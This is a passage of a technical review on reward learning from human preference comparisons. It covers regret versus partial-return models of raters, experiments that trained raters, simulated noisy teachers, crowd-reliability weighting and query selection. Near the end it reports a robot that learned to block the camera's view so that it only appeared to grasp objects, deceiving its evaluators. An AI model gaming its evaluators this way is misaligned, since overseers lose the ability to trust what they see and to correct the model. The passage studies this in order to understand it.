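Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. Some of the remaining loss comes from ties. The models give ties no separate probability, so their loss on each one is at least 0.693. The two losses would probably have been closer if the sample had included fewer pairs on which regret and partial return disagree.

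A second test supports the view that people look beyond the reward inside the segment. Knox and colleagues took pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return and found that answers still varied with the change in the van's position. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large enough to test (p < 0.0001).

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues tried adding a constant rate of random answers to each model and fitting that rate to the data, but this did not improve any predictions. They had already removed the least attentive workers, so the adjustment may still help with an unfiltered crowd.

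### Half an allowance for the start

The best model in the table scores a segment by a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = w_0 V(s_0) + w_R R(\sigma) + w_T V(s_T).$$

Partial return, bootstrapped return and regret are special cases of this formula if each move has only one possible result and the rater knows the true state values. Fitting the weights to the answers therefore shows where people fall among the three.

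| Rule | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of a segment's final position almost as much weight as the reward within the segment. They also adjusted for the value of the starting position, but only about half as much as regret does. If one van starts in a position worth 10 points more than the other's, regret deducts all 10 points, while these workers deducted about 5 on average. Their judgements were therefore roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return.

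In the delivery example from the discussion of start states, regret favoured the van that drove correctly from far away, and bootstrapped return favoured the one that started close to the destination and wandered off. With the fitted weights, raters would choose the wandering van about 53% of the time, because its head start almost exactly cancels its bad driving. Their answers would therefore contain very little information about which van drove better.

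This calculation applies an average over 50 people to one invented pair. The average may also combine two groups, one that takes full account of where a segment starts and one that ignores it. Poor estimates of a position's value could also lower the weight on the start, but they should lower the weight on the end as well, and that weight is nearly 1. So people probably do pay less attention to where a segment begins.

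### What the mismatch cost the agent

Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the answers under each assumption and computed the best policy for each function. They scored the policies from 0 for random driving to 1 for the best possible driving, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

With about 180 answers or more, assuming either regret or partial return always led to near-optimal driving, although assuming regret usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 answers, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant except with the smallest training sets. On this task, wrongly assuming partial return mainly increased the number of answers needed.

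The partial-return learner succeeded only because Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of answers purely to help it. In the first batch, both vans in each pair made the same number of paid moves, so the answers could not show whether an extra move earns or costs money. With these answers alone, the partial-return learner always did worse than random driving, while the regret learner was always near-optimal. The second batch included pairs in which one van finished earlier than the other. The workers could judge these pairs without knowing why they mattered, although whoever chose the pairs had to know.

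The regret learner is slower because it has to estimate the best possible behaviour for each reward function it considers. The reward here depended on only six features of a small map, and Knox and colleagues describe scaling the method to complex tasks as a problem for future research.

### Changing the raters instead of the algorithm

If people and the algorithm compare segments by different rules, researchers can change either the algorithm's rule or the people's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the people's rule in a paper first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They used the same van task and trained people in it in much the same way. They aimed to change only how people turned their idea of a good delivery into answers, not the idea itself.

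Judging by partial return and judging by regret can lead to opposite preferences. Suppose two vans start on the same square of ordinary road. The first drives three squares towards the destination and has a partial return of −3. The second drives three squares away from it and passes over a coin, so its partial return is −2. A rater who judges by partial return should prefer the second van, although it is going the wrong way. Regret favours the first van, which has lost nothing, while the second has lost 4 points, two on the way out and two that it will need to get back.

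The researchers tried to move people towards each rule in several ways. They displayed the relevant number next to each segment, taught people to calculate it, taught it in one task and tested it in another, or only reworded the question. Each experiment had a control group that got none of this help. The table shows how often people's answers matched those of a rater who follows the rule perfectly.

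| What the researchers changed | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule in a different task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All four attempts to move people towards partial return had a statistically significant effect. For regret, the only attempts that had one were showing people the number and teaching them the rule in the same task.

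### Displaying the number

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. The interface called partial return the "score" and regret the "opportunity cost". The instructions did not tell people to use the number, and about a quarter of their answers disagreed with it.

For both rules, reward functions fitted to the influenced answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's answers. The one exception was partial return with the largest training set, where the two did equally well. This confirms that a closer match between the rater's rule and the learner's rule can help. But the method is not practical, because it requires calculating the true reward of every segment, and raters are unnecessary if a program can do that.

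In most of these pairs, the two vans began on different squares. The regret display included the best possible score from each start, so the figure already allowed for one van having a better start. People could therefore read the correct figure off the screen without being able to work it out themselves.

### Teaching the rule

The second experiment had ten people in each group. The partial return group first learned to calculate a van's "score so far". They then compared six practice pairs without guidance, learned that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, and compared six more pairs with feedback. The researchers then warned them against mistakes such as choosing a van because it looked likely to earn more later, and gave them another six pairs with feedback. Finally, each person compared 50 pairs on a map not used in the lessons.

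People learning regret followed the same steps with a different number, the "biggest possible final score", which is what the van has collected plus the most it can still collect. In this experiment, the two segments in each pair started in the same state, so the researchers left the value of that state out of the lessons because it would have cancelled out.

That simplification limits what we can learn from the experiment about clips with different starts. The biggest possible final score is the bootstrapped return with accurate values, which doesn't adjust for a better start. People in the 2022 data made half of that adjustment without any teaching, and this lesson might have stopped them from making it.

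The researchers also changed the final question to suit each lesson. They asked people who had learned partial return which path had the highest score so far, but asked the control group which path they preferred. The results therefore show the combined effect of the lesson and the question, and the question alone may account for part of the change.

The lessons also added about 15 minutes per person, judging by the pay. In a pilot, people without the lessons finished in about half the time, so the researchers set that group's pay at $3.75 instead of $7.50, based on a rate of $15 an hour.

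### Better answers and a worse agent

Teaching raters about regret improved the agents. When the learner assumed that raters compare segments by regret, reward functions fitted to the taught group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's answers.

Raters taught about partial return gave answers that fitted the standard formula better, but the agents trained on those answers drove comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of pairs. Most segments in this experiment consisted of three random moves, and the set lacked the pairs that a partial-return learner needs to learn whether finishing early is good.

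To test this explanation, the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other was still driving, and had a program label them by partial return. The standard learner then reached near-optimal driving more often with every set of answers, so the lack of such pairs was at least part of the problem.

However, the standard learner did well on answers from people who had been taught to compare segments by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had learned the optimal advantage and treated it as a reward, which an earlier paper by Knox and others had shown to be fairly harmless. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, a project that uses the standard algorithm could do better by teaching its raters a rule that the algorithm does not assume. Raters would not learn this rule by studying the algorithm, because its formula uses partial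 return.

People also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The lower rating makes sense if the partial-return rule sometimes required people to prefer a van that was driving away from its destination.

### Taking the rule to a new task

A real project could not use a task's true reward to teach raters a rule, because the raters are there to help discover that reward. The researchers therefore repeated the lessons with the van and then tested people on a different task, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Asteroid fields, gold and space junk replaced the brick, coins and roadblocks, and the rewards were different. Each group again had ten people.

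People who had learned partial return with the van matched it in 86% of their answers about the spaceship, compared with 60% in the control group. The lessons in regret made no measurable difference to the answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second task. In a survey afterwards, people taught regret reported more difficulty concentrating than people taught partial return, and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had been taught. Both differences were significant, and neither had appeared in the experiment with only one task.

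| Average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 | Learned partial return | Learned regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty in concentrating (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own ability to calculate the number (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always agreed) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The explanation is plausible, but the survey supports it only modestly. An average of 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so these people do not seem to have been exhausted. The difficulty of the calculation may have mattered more than tiredness. A person has to plan the best route from the end of the segment to find the most a spaceship can still earn, but needs only a few additions to find the partial return.

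There was also little room for improvement, since the control group already matched regret in 73% of its answers and no group in any of the experiments exceeded 76%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge decisions quickly and intuitively, because people seem to lean towards regret without calculating anything.

Answers from people who had learned regret still led to better agents in the spaceship task than the control group's answers did. This may be because two sets of answers can match a rule equally often but differ in which pairs they get wrong. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers judged all the improvements in driving by comparing curves and ran no significance tests.

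### Changing only the question

The simplest intervention kept the training the same and changed only the question people answered. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Another group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return, and a third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. Each group had nine people.

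Asking raters about outcomes raised their answers' agreement with partial return from 55% to 65%, while asking about decisions had no significant effect. Reward functions fitted to either group's answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted to the control group's answers.

The result for outcomes is relevant to the 2017 contractors, who were told to judge only what happened in the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered, but did not use, a question with almost the same instruction. In the van experiment, the change in position still influenced answers whichever question people saw. If a single sentence only partly changes how people judge, some contractors probably kept crediting good positions despite their instructions. Their guidance was fuller than one sentence, though, so it may have had a larger effect.

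The wording of a question can also have unexpected effects. In a further experiment with ten people per group, the map contained tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers intended the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including any effect of luck. Instead, it moved them significantly towards judging the quality of the decision. The question about decision-making again did not have this effect.

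### Systematic mismatch as well as noise

In all four experiments in the table, the control groups, which had no lessons, gave answers that matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. In three of the experiments, people had seen the van's score so far during the practice drives and been told how to calculate it. Even people who knew what partial return was tended not to judge by it unless the researchers told them to.

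Not knowing the algorithm's rule therefore left a consistent difference between what people meant and what the standard formula assumes, on top of any random mistakes. Understanding the task does not remove this difference and may increase it, because only someone who understands the task can recognise a wrong turn before it reduces the reward.

A consistent difference is not always harmful, since the standard learner can still find the right policies from answers based on regret. Raters only partly allow for where a segment starts, which is probably the more serious problem because their answers still include about half of the bonus for good starting positions. None of the lessons addressed this problem.

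These experiments are the closest available test of whether raters need to understand the algorithm, but they taught people only a rule for comparing segments, not how a program would turn their answers into rewards. The lessons in partial return succeeded, which suggests that a rater can follow the algorithm's assumption without knowing that there is an algorithm. This result doesn't show what raters would do if they understood the whole process and had to choose their own rule.

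### How far the results reach

Everyone in these experiments learned the true reward function before comparing segments. This let the researchers check the answers, but it removed much of the uncertainty that raters normally face. The state of the task was the vehicle's position on a map, so nothing in it was hidden, unlike the number of lives in an Atari game.

The researchers also excluded many people. In the experiment with reworded questions, they removed 33 of 60 for failing the test of the rules or preferring a drive that hit a sheep. In the experiment that taught the rule with the van, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 who had learned partial return, but only 1 of 11 who had learned regret. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that learning regret, which involves practice in finding the best possible score, may teach people the task as well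 as the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better knowledge of the rewards does not explain their main results, because if it did, one group should have matched both rules best, and none did.

The researchers dropped "can't tell" answers, so the results show little about pairs that people cannot judge. Of 500 pairs, the control group could not judge 27, compared with 9 for people who had learned regret and 3 for those who had learned partial return. A clear rule makes nearly every pair answerable, which means fewer labels are lost, but it could also hide pairs in which the segments don't show enough to support a judgement.

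The significance tests treated each answer as independent evidence, but fifty answers from one person are related, because someone who misunderstands a lesson will probably repeat the mistake. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two unusual individuals can also shift the result, so the p-values probably overstate how certain the effects are. The large shifts towards partial return are the most convincing because they appeared in separate groups and in two different tasks.

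The practical lessons and the reworded questions all used pairs of segments with the same start state. The paper's learning method also assumes equal start states, although the experiment that displayed the numbers mostly used pairs with different ones. There is still no evidence that people can learn to allow fully for different start states on their own.

### Raters who know that they are teaching

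Telling raters more about the process could also change what they are trying to do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that people often adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. They cite two papers by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and *Do people think fast or slow when training AI?* (2025). In the 2024 experiments, people decided whether to accept proposed splits of money, and those who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers.

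This suggests that a better-informed rater is not always a better one. The standard formula treats an answer as a report of which segment was better. A rater who answers to teach the agent may instead choose the segment that sets the better example, even if the agent performed worse in it. The designers may welcome this if they want the agent to learn the norm that the example sets, but the formula will still wrongly treat the choice as a report of which segment was better. The experiments on splitting money did not involve comparing segments, so the size of any such effect on those comparisons is unknown.

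People who reward and punish a learner directly also tend to assume a different kind of learner from the one they have. In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Mark Ho and colleagues found that people use rewards and punishments mainly to signal what they want, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm only maximises the reward it receives. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues found that, contrary to what many algorithms had assumed, people's feedback on an action depends partly on how the learner has been behaving.

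Comparisons avoid part of this problem because the rater only chooses between two segments and does not decide how much praise either deserves. But a rater can still choose a segment to encourage the agent, as the annotator in the 2018 Atari experiments seems to have done.

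## Simulations of mistaken, skipped and unclear comparisons

A real rater may misjudge one pair, skip the next and press the wrong key on a third, so experiments with people rarely show how much harm each kind of error does. A program that stands in for the rater can make a single kind of error at an exact rate. It also answers instantly, so researchers can repeat a training run many times. But a simulated rater makes only the errors its programmers thought of.

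### Six simulated teachers

The benchmark *B-Pref* provides six such programs, called teachers. One is a perfect oracle, and each of the others has a single fault.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with the higher partial return |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |
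| Skip | Declines to answer if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the partial returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |

The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold to decide what counts as "enough" and "close". The threshold is 10% of the reward that the current agent earns on average in a segment of that length. If an agent averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step segment averages 25 points and the threshold is 2.5. The threshold therefore rises as the agent improves.

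The Myopic teacher simulates people who remember the end of a clip best. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 1% of the last step's weight.

The researchers tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is their updated version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without feedback, so that early clips show varied behaviour. It also rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose answers are never wrong, but often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. The paper charts these results but gives no general figure for how much each fault reduces performance. It draws no conclusion about the Myopic teacher.

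The poor results with the Stochastic teacher are surprising, because its errors follow exactly the pattern used in the standard formula to infer the size of a difference. The information in that pattern evidently did not make up for the wrong labels, even with up to 2,000 questions about the walking robots and 20,000 about the robot arms.

On the four-legged robot Quadruped, the hardest of the walking tasks, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. The Equal teacher probably helped for the reason proposed for the real crowd's ties, which is that an oracle's firm answer exaggerates a tiny difference. The Skip teacher must help in some other way, because it discards pairs of poor segments but still gives firm answers on close pairs of good ones.

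*B-Pref* also tested the pace of questions, which Christiano and colleagues had blamed for some of their contractors' shortcomings. With the Oracle answering, PEBBLE performed similarly in most tasks whether it asked more questions early, more late or the same number throughout. All three schedules were orderly, though, unlike that of a contractor who answers a large batch in one sitting.

### What random errors do to an answer

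Suppose a careful rater would prefer segment 1 with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers are reversed by accident. The probability of an answer for segment 1 becomes $p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the preference keeps its direction even as it moves towards an even split. With enough answers, the learner can still identify the better segment.

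When some answers are reversed, the learner underestimates reward differences, and collecting more answers does not correct this. With 10% of answers reversed, a true reward difference of 1 leads to the better option being chosen 68% of the time instead of 73%, which the standard formula converts to a difference of 0.78. A true difference of 5 shrinks much more, to 2.1. This can change an agent's behaviour. Suppose an action brings three gains of 1 and one penalty of 5. Its true value is −2, but if the learner estimates each part from separate comparisons, the estimates add up to about +0.2 and the agent takes the action. A preference model that includes the right error rate avoids this distortion, which is a reason to allow for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

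Errors also raise the number of answers needed. For nearly even pairs, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies that number by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 1.6 when the error rate is 10%, 6 when it is 30% and 25 when it is 40%.

### Majority votes and shared errors

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

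$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Taking a majority vote of five answers about one pair can give less information than collecting one answer about each of five pairs. A fully reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives 1 bit of information. If each answer is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time and gives 0.36 bits, while single answers about five pairs give 0.59 bits in total. A vote makes sense mainly when the learning algorithm handles wrong labels badly, as the algorithms in *B-Pref* often did.

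Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose that raters favour the segment that starts in a better position, and that in a fifth of the pairs this is the segment the agent played worse. Each rater is right 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest. The average is still 70%, so these raters would score the same as the first group on a test of individual accuracy.

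| Raters per pair | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if the start misleads everyone on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 81% |
| 51 | Over 99% | 80% |

With 51 raters, almost all the remaining errors are on pairs where the start is misleading. A single rater would get 30% of these pairs right, but the majority gets nearly all of them wrong, so voting strengthens the bias towards good positions.

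### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. If researchers knew how accurate each rater was, they could do better by weighting each answer by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of that rater's answer is right 70% of the time.

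These accuracies are usually unknown, because nobody has the right answers to check against. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes Dawid and Skene's 1979 model as one of the earliest attempts to estimate the accuracies and the true answers together. The calculation can start from the majority's answers and work out how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the raters who disagreed less, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so it can correct for someone who presses "left" too often.

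### Crowd-PrefRL

A quicker calculation is possible if raters' errors are independent, answers are recorded as +1 or −1, and each of these is the correct answer half the time. The average product of two raters' answers is then $(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, because the raters agree more often than chance only when both tend to track the correct answer. The average product is 0.32 for raters with accuracies of 90% and 70%, and 0.08 for raters with accuracies of 70% and 60%. The products for all pairs of raters can therefore be used to find the most accurate rater without knowing the right answers.

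*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied this idea to comparisons of behaviour. It used the Spectral Meta-Learner, a 2014 method that takes the raters' weights from the main pattern in that table (its leading eigenvector) and adds up the weighted answers. The method was tested only on simulated raters, with faults like those in *B-Pref*. Most of these raters had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found in people.

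Chhan and colleagues drew 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 raters). The weighted answers were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. They were also more accurate than the best single rater in nearly all crowds. The advantage over voting grew as raters differed more in accuracy, as expected, since weighting votes equally is appropriate when raters are equally accurate.

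The researchers then trained three simulated robots on labels from two crowds of 15 raters. Weighting produced better agents on all three robots in the crowd where it removed about 4 points of error. The agents differed less in the crowd where weighting barely changed the labels. Each result is the average of the six training runs left after the researchers removed the two best and two worst of ten. The method needs every rater to label every pair, so a crowd of 15 requires 15 answers per label.

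The weights can also reveal a group of raters who want something different. In a test with a hopping robot, 11 simulated raters preferred forward speed and 4 preferred height. When the robot was partly trained, a weight of about zero separated the two groups. After more training, the robot did well at both goals and the weights no longer separated the groups, because the raters no longer disagreed about the clips.

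This ability could backfire if most raters shared the bias towards good starting positions. The method treats the majority's view as correct, so it would give less weight to the few raters who correctly allowed for the starting position. If these raters disagreed with the majority often enough, the method would count their answers in reverse.

### Reliability that varies from label to label

Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, estimate the reliability of each label instead of each rater. They build on a 2013 model called Crowd-BT, which gives a rater's answer for segment 1 the probability

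$$\alpha\,\hat P + (1-\alpha)(1-\hat P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the Bradley-Terry prediction and $\alpha$ is the rater's reliability. If $\alpha$ is 50%, this probability is 50% whatever the rewards are, so the reward model learns nothing from that rater.

In their version, a neural network computes a separate $\alpha$ for each label from the rater's identity, other raters' answers to the same pair and the current reward model's own prediction. Including the prediction helps when few people have labelled a pair. But the reward model then influences which labels it learns from, so an early mistake could cause answers that would correct it to be discounted.

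Zhang and Kashima simulated 2,500 raters with an average accuracy of 70%. Each labelled at most 20 pairs of 30-step clips, and no pair had more than ten labels. The researchers trained agents on recordings of four Atari games, repeating each experiment three times. In Enduro and Seaquest, agents trained with the new method had the best final scores. In Beamrider and Breakout, agents trained on majority votes reached similar scores more slowly.

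It is unclear which part of the method helps. In further tests in Breakout, the older Crowd-BT model did slightly better than the full version. In Seaquest, leaving out the reward model's prediction made the results significantly worse. Each simulated rater's chance of error was the same for every pair, so these tests contain no pairs that are hard for everyone, which are a main reason for estimating reliability label by label.

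### Trainers who judge single actions

Erskine and colleagues estimate how reliable trainers are and also choose which questions to ask them. Their simulated trainers judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing segments, and the agent also receives the task's ordinary reward. The method builds on Advise, an algorithm that multiplies an action's weight by $C/(1-C)$ when a trainer calls the action right, where $C$ is the probability that the trainer's feedback is correct. The weight rises ninefold if $C$ is 0.9 but falls to 43% of its previous value if $C$ is 0.3.

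Advise needs a value for $C$ in advance. In a small Pac-Man-like game, agents with $C$ set to 0.8 did poorly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that estimated $C$ from the feedback did well at every level, though agents given the correct value did even better.

In the main tests, four trainers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent asked about the actions whose merit was most uncertain. The most realistic task was controlling insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. For a virtual adult, blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on random actions and 89% with feedback on uncertain ones. In a taxi game with many good routes, feedback on uncertain actions was almost no better than feedback on random ones. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in such tasks, uncertainty often means only that several actions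 are acceptable.

These methods protect against careless and even hostile raters if most of the crowd's information is sound. None of the three studies used human raters, and none simulated a misconception shared by most raters.

### Dropping, tying or guessing

An unclear comparison differs from a mistake because the rater may know that the pair is hard to judge. The available keys then determine how the rater can respond.

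Dropping an unclear pair adds no false information, but it wastes the time spent viewing the pair. That can be a lot of time if many pairs are unclear. Dropping pairs also leaves gaps in what the reward model learns, since the dropped pairs are not a random sample. If raters skip every clip in which a pendulum has left the screen, the model gets no guidance about being off the screen.

A tie is useful when the segments are about equally good, but harmful when the rater presses "tie" to mean "I don't know" because they could not see enough to judge. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 98% preference for one segment. In the standard loss, a tie then pulls the predicted difference towards zero about half as hard as a wrong answer would.

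If neither key is available, the rater has to guess. Most pairs get only one answer, so the model is trained on a single guess as if it were a firm preference. Guesses may also be biased. Someone who can't tell which ship was flown better may choose the one in less danger, because the danger is visible. The forced answer would then add to the bias towards good positions, and a "can't tell" key would prevent this.

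### Why uncertain pairs are often unclear

Many algorithms select the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, because answers about those pairs should improve it most. But a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model has not learned enough to tell the segments apart or that it has learned they are equally good. In the second case, a person is likely to find the pair hard to judge too.

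Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest when a prediction is 50%, so it can't distinguish these causes. Comparing several reward models helps somewhat. If three models predict 10%, 50% and 90%, their disagreement shows that there is something to learn, while three predictions of 50% show no disagreement. But the models may disagree over a difference too small for a person to see.

*B-Pref* compared ways of choosing pairs on Quadruped, using the Equal teacher and 2,000 questions. Choosing pairs by entropy or disagreement produced more ties than choosing them at random, yet the agents earned higher returns. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour was no better than random choice and took longer.

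In *LEMUR* (2026), which studies teachers with conflicting preferences, choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size needed worked only modestly better than choosing pairs at random. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more than which segments the algorithm chose.

### CLARIFY

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid unclear pairs by learning from earlier ones. Their method represents each segment as a point in an abstract space. During training, it moves two points apart if a rater could choose between the segments and together if the rater skipped the pair. It also uses raters' choices to gather preferred segments in one region and rejected segments in another.

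The distance between two points then indicates whether a new pair is likely to be clear. The program estimates from past answers how often pairs at each distance were clear, and favours distances where most pairs were clear. This removes pairs that a rater would probably skip. From the remaining pairs, the program picks those on which several reward models disagree most.

For most tests, Mu and colleagues used a simulated teacher that skips a pair when the partial returns are close, even if both segments are good. *B-Pref*'s Skip teacher would have answered many of those pairs. In the results below, returns counted as close if they differed by less than half of an average segment's reward. The table gives the share of chosen pairs that the teacher could answer. OPRL is an existing method that picks the pairs with the most disagreement.

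| Task | CLARIFY | Basic reward model | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

OPRL wasted by far the most questions, yet its agents had an average return of 646 in walking, compared with 323 for the basic reward model. This fits the finding from *B-Pref* that uncertain pairs can be worth asking about even though they cause ties. CLARIFY's agents averaged 796 in walking and also did best in most of the other tasks, though not always by a clear margin.

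Choosing pairs for clarity alone works poorly. When Mu and colleagues chose the pairs most likely to be clear, success at turning the dial fell from 78% to 61%, and success at sweeping fell from 68% to 49%. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. Training only on the pairs that the real crowd agreed about most had a similar drawback.

Mu and colleagues ran a small test with people who knew the aim of the task. For the walking robot, these people gave 100 answers in each of three runs per method.

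| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Average return of the agent | 421 | 266 |

The difference in accuracy is larger than the difference in skipped pairs, so people apparently answered many close pairs instead of skipping them, and often got them wrong. In a separate test, people could judge a larger share of pairs, and judged them more accurately, when the difference in return was larger. Simulating a teacher that skips close pairs but never errs on the rest therefore overestimates how well methods that choose close pairs perform. With three runs per method and one task, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

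### Predicting whether the rater will answer

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) scores each pair of images by multiplying the information expected from an answer by the chance of getting one. A pair with 0.6 expected bits and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.12, while a pair with 0.3 expected bits and a 90% chance scores 0.27, so the program selects the second pair. A small neural network predicts the chance of an answer from how different the two images look, and is updated after each response.

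The raters in this study are vision-language models, which are AI systems that can interpret images. They compare single images instead of clips. When the researchers showed five models pairs of images from nearly the same moment of a task, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 62% of the answers they gave were correct. For the images furthest apart in time, they declined 28% of the time, and almost all their answers were correct.

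Wu and colleagues built a simulated rater that declined and erred at these rates to compare ways of choosing pairs. The task was for a robot arm to learn to open a drawer.

| How the program chose pairs | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| Most informative | 21% |
| Most likely to get an answer | 70% |
| Both combined | 81% |

Choosing questions by information alone helped little because the rater often declined to answer or made mistakes. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 24 percentage points, so the 11-point gain from combining the two criteria is less certain than the large gain from asking answerable questions. With a real vision-language model, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 questions, compared with 1,640 for an earlier method that chose pairs at random. Both received similar numbers of usable answers (676 and 729), so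 most of the difference came from SPEAR asking fewer questions that went unanswered.

The method may not work as well with people. Two clips can look very different and still be hard to compare, for instance if one starts in the middle of a fight and the other on an empty screen. A predictor based on visual difference might favour such pairs, and it could learn to avoid them only if people said when they could not judge.

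*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) accounts for what the rater pays attention to. For each question, its preference model gives each feature of the behaviour a weight for how strongly it influences the answer. A weight of zero means that the rater ignores that feature. For example, a rater comparing two robot routes that differ in speed and in distance from an obstacle might consider only the distance. A standard model would wrongly assign speed no value, whereas this one can leave its value open. The benefit depends on guessing correctly what the rater will notice.

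### Start states in the simulations

None of the experiments in *B-Pref*, the three crowd studies, *CLARIFY* or *SPEAR* varied whether two segments began in the same state. *B-Pref* mentions initial states among its limitations, but that limitation is about whether a learned reward function still works when an agent starts in a new state.

*B-Pref* draws segments at random from everything the agent has done, so the two segments in most pairs start in different states. This doesn't directly affect the answers, because all its teachers judge by the reward inside each segment. The Myopic teacher only changes how much each of those rewards counts. The teachers in *Crowd-PrefRL* and *CLARIFY* also judge by the reward inside each segment. Good results with such teachers show that an algorithm can learn from segments with different starts if its raters ignore the start. The 2017 instructions asked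 raters to do this, but untrained people don't fully do so.

The closest to a direct test is Marklund and Van Roy's small grid simulation, in which matching the segments' end states helped the learner recover the reward sooner. Testing the effect of matching start states would require a teacher that also counts the value of the states where a segment begins and ends. That teacher could reasonably use the weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's answers. Researchers could then train agents on pairs with matched and unmatched starts, at the same rate of random error, and measure how much of the loss remains as the number of raters grows.

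## When the rater cannot see whether the behaviour is good

A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI described this in its 2017 post as an example of an agent tricking its evaluators.

The raters needed to know how far the gripper was from the object, which the image did not make clear. Knowing the task better would not have helped, since everyone knows what picking something up looks like. Raters face a similar problem when they do not know what happened before or after a clip, but here the missing fact was about the time the clip covered.

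### Why training favours appearances

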